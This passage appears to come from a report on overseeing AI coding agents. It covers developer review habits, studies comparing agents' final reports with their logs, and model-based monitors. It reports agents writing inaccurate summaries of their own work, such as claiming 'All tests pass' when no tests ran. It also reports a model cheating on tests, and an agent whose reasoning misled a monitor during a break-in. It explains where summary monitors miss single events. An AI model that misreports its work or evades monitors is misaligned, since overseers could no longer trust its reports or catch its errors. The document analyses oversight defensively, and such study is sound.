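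Interviews suggest that developers rely on similar signals at work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at one company. The developers rarely watched agents in real time. Afterwards, many treated a passing test as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the agent's explanations, or assumed that the agent had followed its plan. Some trusted the agent more when they knew less about the subject.

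The developers did not take these shortcuts everywhere. One developer read and approved every line of code that other systems depended on, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. The developers also gave agents fairly small tasks, so a quick review was easier to justify than it would be after a day of autonomous work. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect such habits to conflict with the AI Act's oversight duties.

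### What agents report about their own work

Developers most often see an agent's work through the report it writes when it finishes. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these reports with the logs in a public collection of 5,851 coding sessions. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions in its session. A model given only the report had an F1 score of 0.20 when it tried to reconstruct the types of action in the log.

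These figures mostly show that reports are short. The method matches each claim to at most one action, and the median session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. Such a report can cover at most 4/59, or 7%, of the actions, even if one of its claims accurately describes twenty edits. A reader who correctly inferred four of the 59 actions and made no false inferences would score only 2 × 4/(4 + 59) = 0.13. A low score therefore does not mean that a report leaves out anything important.

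The study's comparison of reports with plans is more useful to an overseer. The researchers reduced the agent's plan (P), log (L) and report (R) to sequences of action types, such as reading, writing and executing. They then measured the longest common subsequence (LCS) of two sequences, which is the longest series of items that appears in both in the same order, with or without gaps:

divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L)/|P|

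repair = LCS(R, P)/|R| − LCS(R, L)/|R|

The vertical bars stand for the length of a sequence. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, change it and run the tests. It reads the file, changes it, reads it again and changes it again, but never runs the tests. It then reports that it read the file, changed it and ran the tests. Divergence is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. Repair is 3/3 − 2/3 = 0.33. A positive repair value means the report matches the plan better than the log.

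Reports were not generally closer to the plan than to the log. But across 2,327 sessions, repair rose with divergence (a rank correlation of 0.55), and it was typically positive in the sessions with the highest divergence. This is partly a result of how the two measures are defined. When divergence is zero, the log contains the whole plan in order, so anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log, and repair cannot be positive. High divergence allows repair to be positive but does not force it to be, so some of the reports' shift towards the plan is probably real.

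This drift makes the developers' habit of trusting the plan riskier. If a report leans towards a plan that the agent abandoned, the report will match the plan, and an overseer will have to check the log to find the problem.

In one case, a report stated "All tests pass", but its log contained only searches through the test files and no command that ran them. In another, the report stated that the agent had created a pull request, but the log showed it only inspecting earlier work. The study cannot establish how common such unsupported claims are, because Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a model to judge whether the log supported each claim, and the model's verdicts agreed only weakly with a human coder's (a kappa of 0.19).

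A program could catch some of these cases without judging the whole report. To check a claim that tests passed, the program can look for a command that ran them and show the overseer its output. This check matters more for claims about results than for claims about actions, because no single log entry corresponds to a claim like "the bug is fixed".

### Summaries and reasoning for model monitors

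Companies that run millions of agent sessions cannot have people read them all, so they use models to oversee them. Anthropic described one method in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (2025). A model summarises each interaction, and a further step combines the summaries into an overview of how someone is using the system. The overview can expose harm that no single interaction shows, such as a click farm, where each click on an advertisement looks harmless.

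The method works better for repeated patterns than for single events. If a detail occurs once and has an 80% chance of surviving each level of summary, it has a 64% chance of surviving two levels. If a pattern appears in 50 interactions and each mention has only a 5% chance of reaching the overview, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, if the chances are independent. A monitor that reads only the overview could detect a click farm but miss the one command that deleted a database. Model judges are also worse at noticing omitted details than invented ones, so checking the overview with another model would recover only some of the omitted details.

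Monitors also differ in whether they can read the agent's reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and others at OpenAI tested both kinds on a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks. A monitor that read the model's reasoning as well as its actions caught far more of the cheating than one that saw only actions and outputs. Without the reasoning, an edit that makes a test pass can look like a legitimate repair even when the agent meant to avoid the real problem.

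An agent's reasoning can also mislead a monitor, as it did when Anthropic's new monitor missed the break-in by Mythos 5. The reasoning is good evidence of what the agent was trying to do, but the raw observations are better evidence of where it was acting. A monitor that receives both can compare them.

Overseers outside the model's developer often have little reasoning to read. Only 11.5% of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained a separate record of the model's thinking, and those entries had a median length of 40 characters. Given such sparse records, encrypted session logs and encrypted compaction, a company that uses an agent may have to oversee it mainly through its actions, even though the agent's developer could use the more informative kind of monitor.

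### When a shorter context helps the overseer

One view is that a short context makes an agent easier to oversee, because an overseer has less to read to find out what the agent could see. A context of 3,000 tokens is roughly 2,250 words, or nine minutes' reading at 240 words a minute. A context of 150,000 tokens would take almost eight hours. A reviewer can quickly establish that the refund policy is missing from a one-page summary, but is unlikely to reread a day's worth of text to check for one rule. The advantage disappears if the provider encrypts the summary.

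However, shortening the context removes the evidence of why the agent acted if the harness overwrites the history. A reviewer then has only the summary, which may itself have caused the error. If it wrongly records the refund as "approved", the reviewer will conclude that the agent did nothing wrong and will not look for the fault in the summariser. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping the source, version and uncertainty of stored evidence when it is summarised, so that "not checked" cannot be changed to "verified" unnoticed.

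Their analysis of 95 failed runs suggests what a discarded history might contain. In 68 of the runs, something in the trace contradicted the agents' error before the failure, and in 60 of those 68 no agent acted on it. In one kind of case, an agent noted that distances were only simulated and still reported the results as verified. A model did the annotation and nobody measured its agreement with human readers, so the counts are uncertain. But if they are roughly right, most of these failures left evidence that a later reader of the full trace could have used. A summary written by the agents that ignored that evidence might well have left it out.

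Keeping a full record in addition to a short summary removes most of the conflict. The agent and the overseer both work from the summary, and either can go back to the record. The summary must be readable, and its statements must link to the recorded events they describe. The record may contain passwords and customers' messages, so the company has to restrict access to it and decide how long to keep it.

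The arrangement helps with investigations more than with routine review. After a wrong refund, an investigator has a reason to open the history, and can rerun the agent from 15:20 with the policy restored to see whether it still pays the refund. A reviewer who sees a tidy summary and a passing check has no such reason. Participants in the third trace study had the full trace beside the new display and still accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers. Routine review therefore needs a prompt to open the history at the right moment, such as an alert when an agent pays a refund above $200 with no approval in the log.
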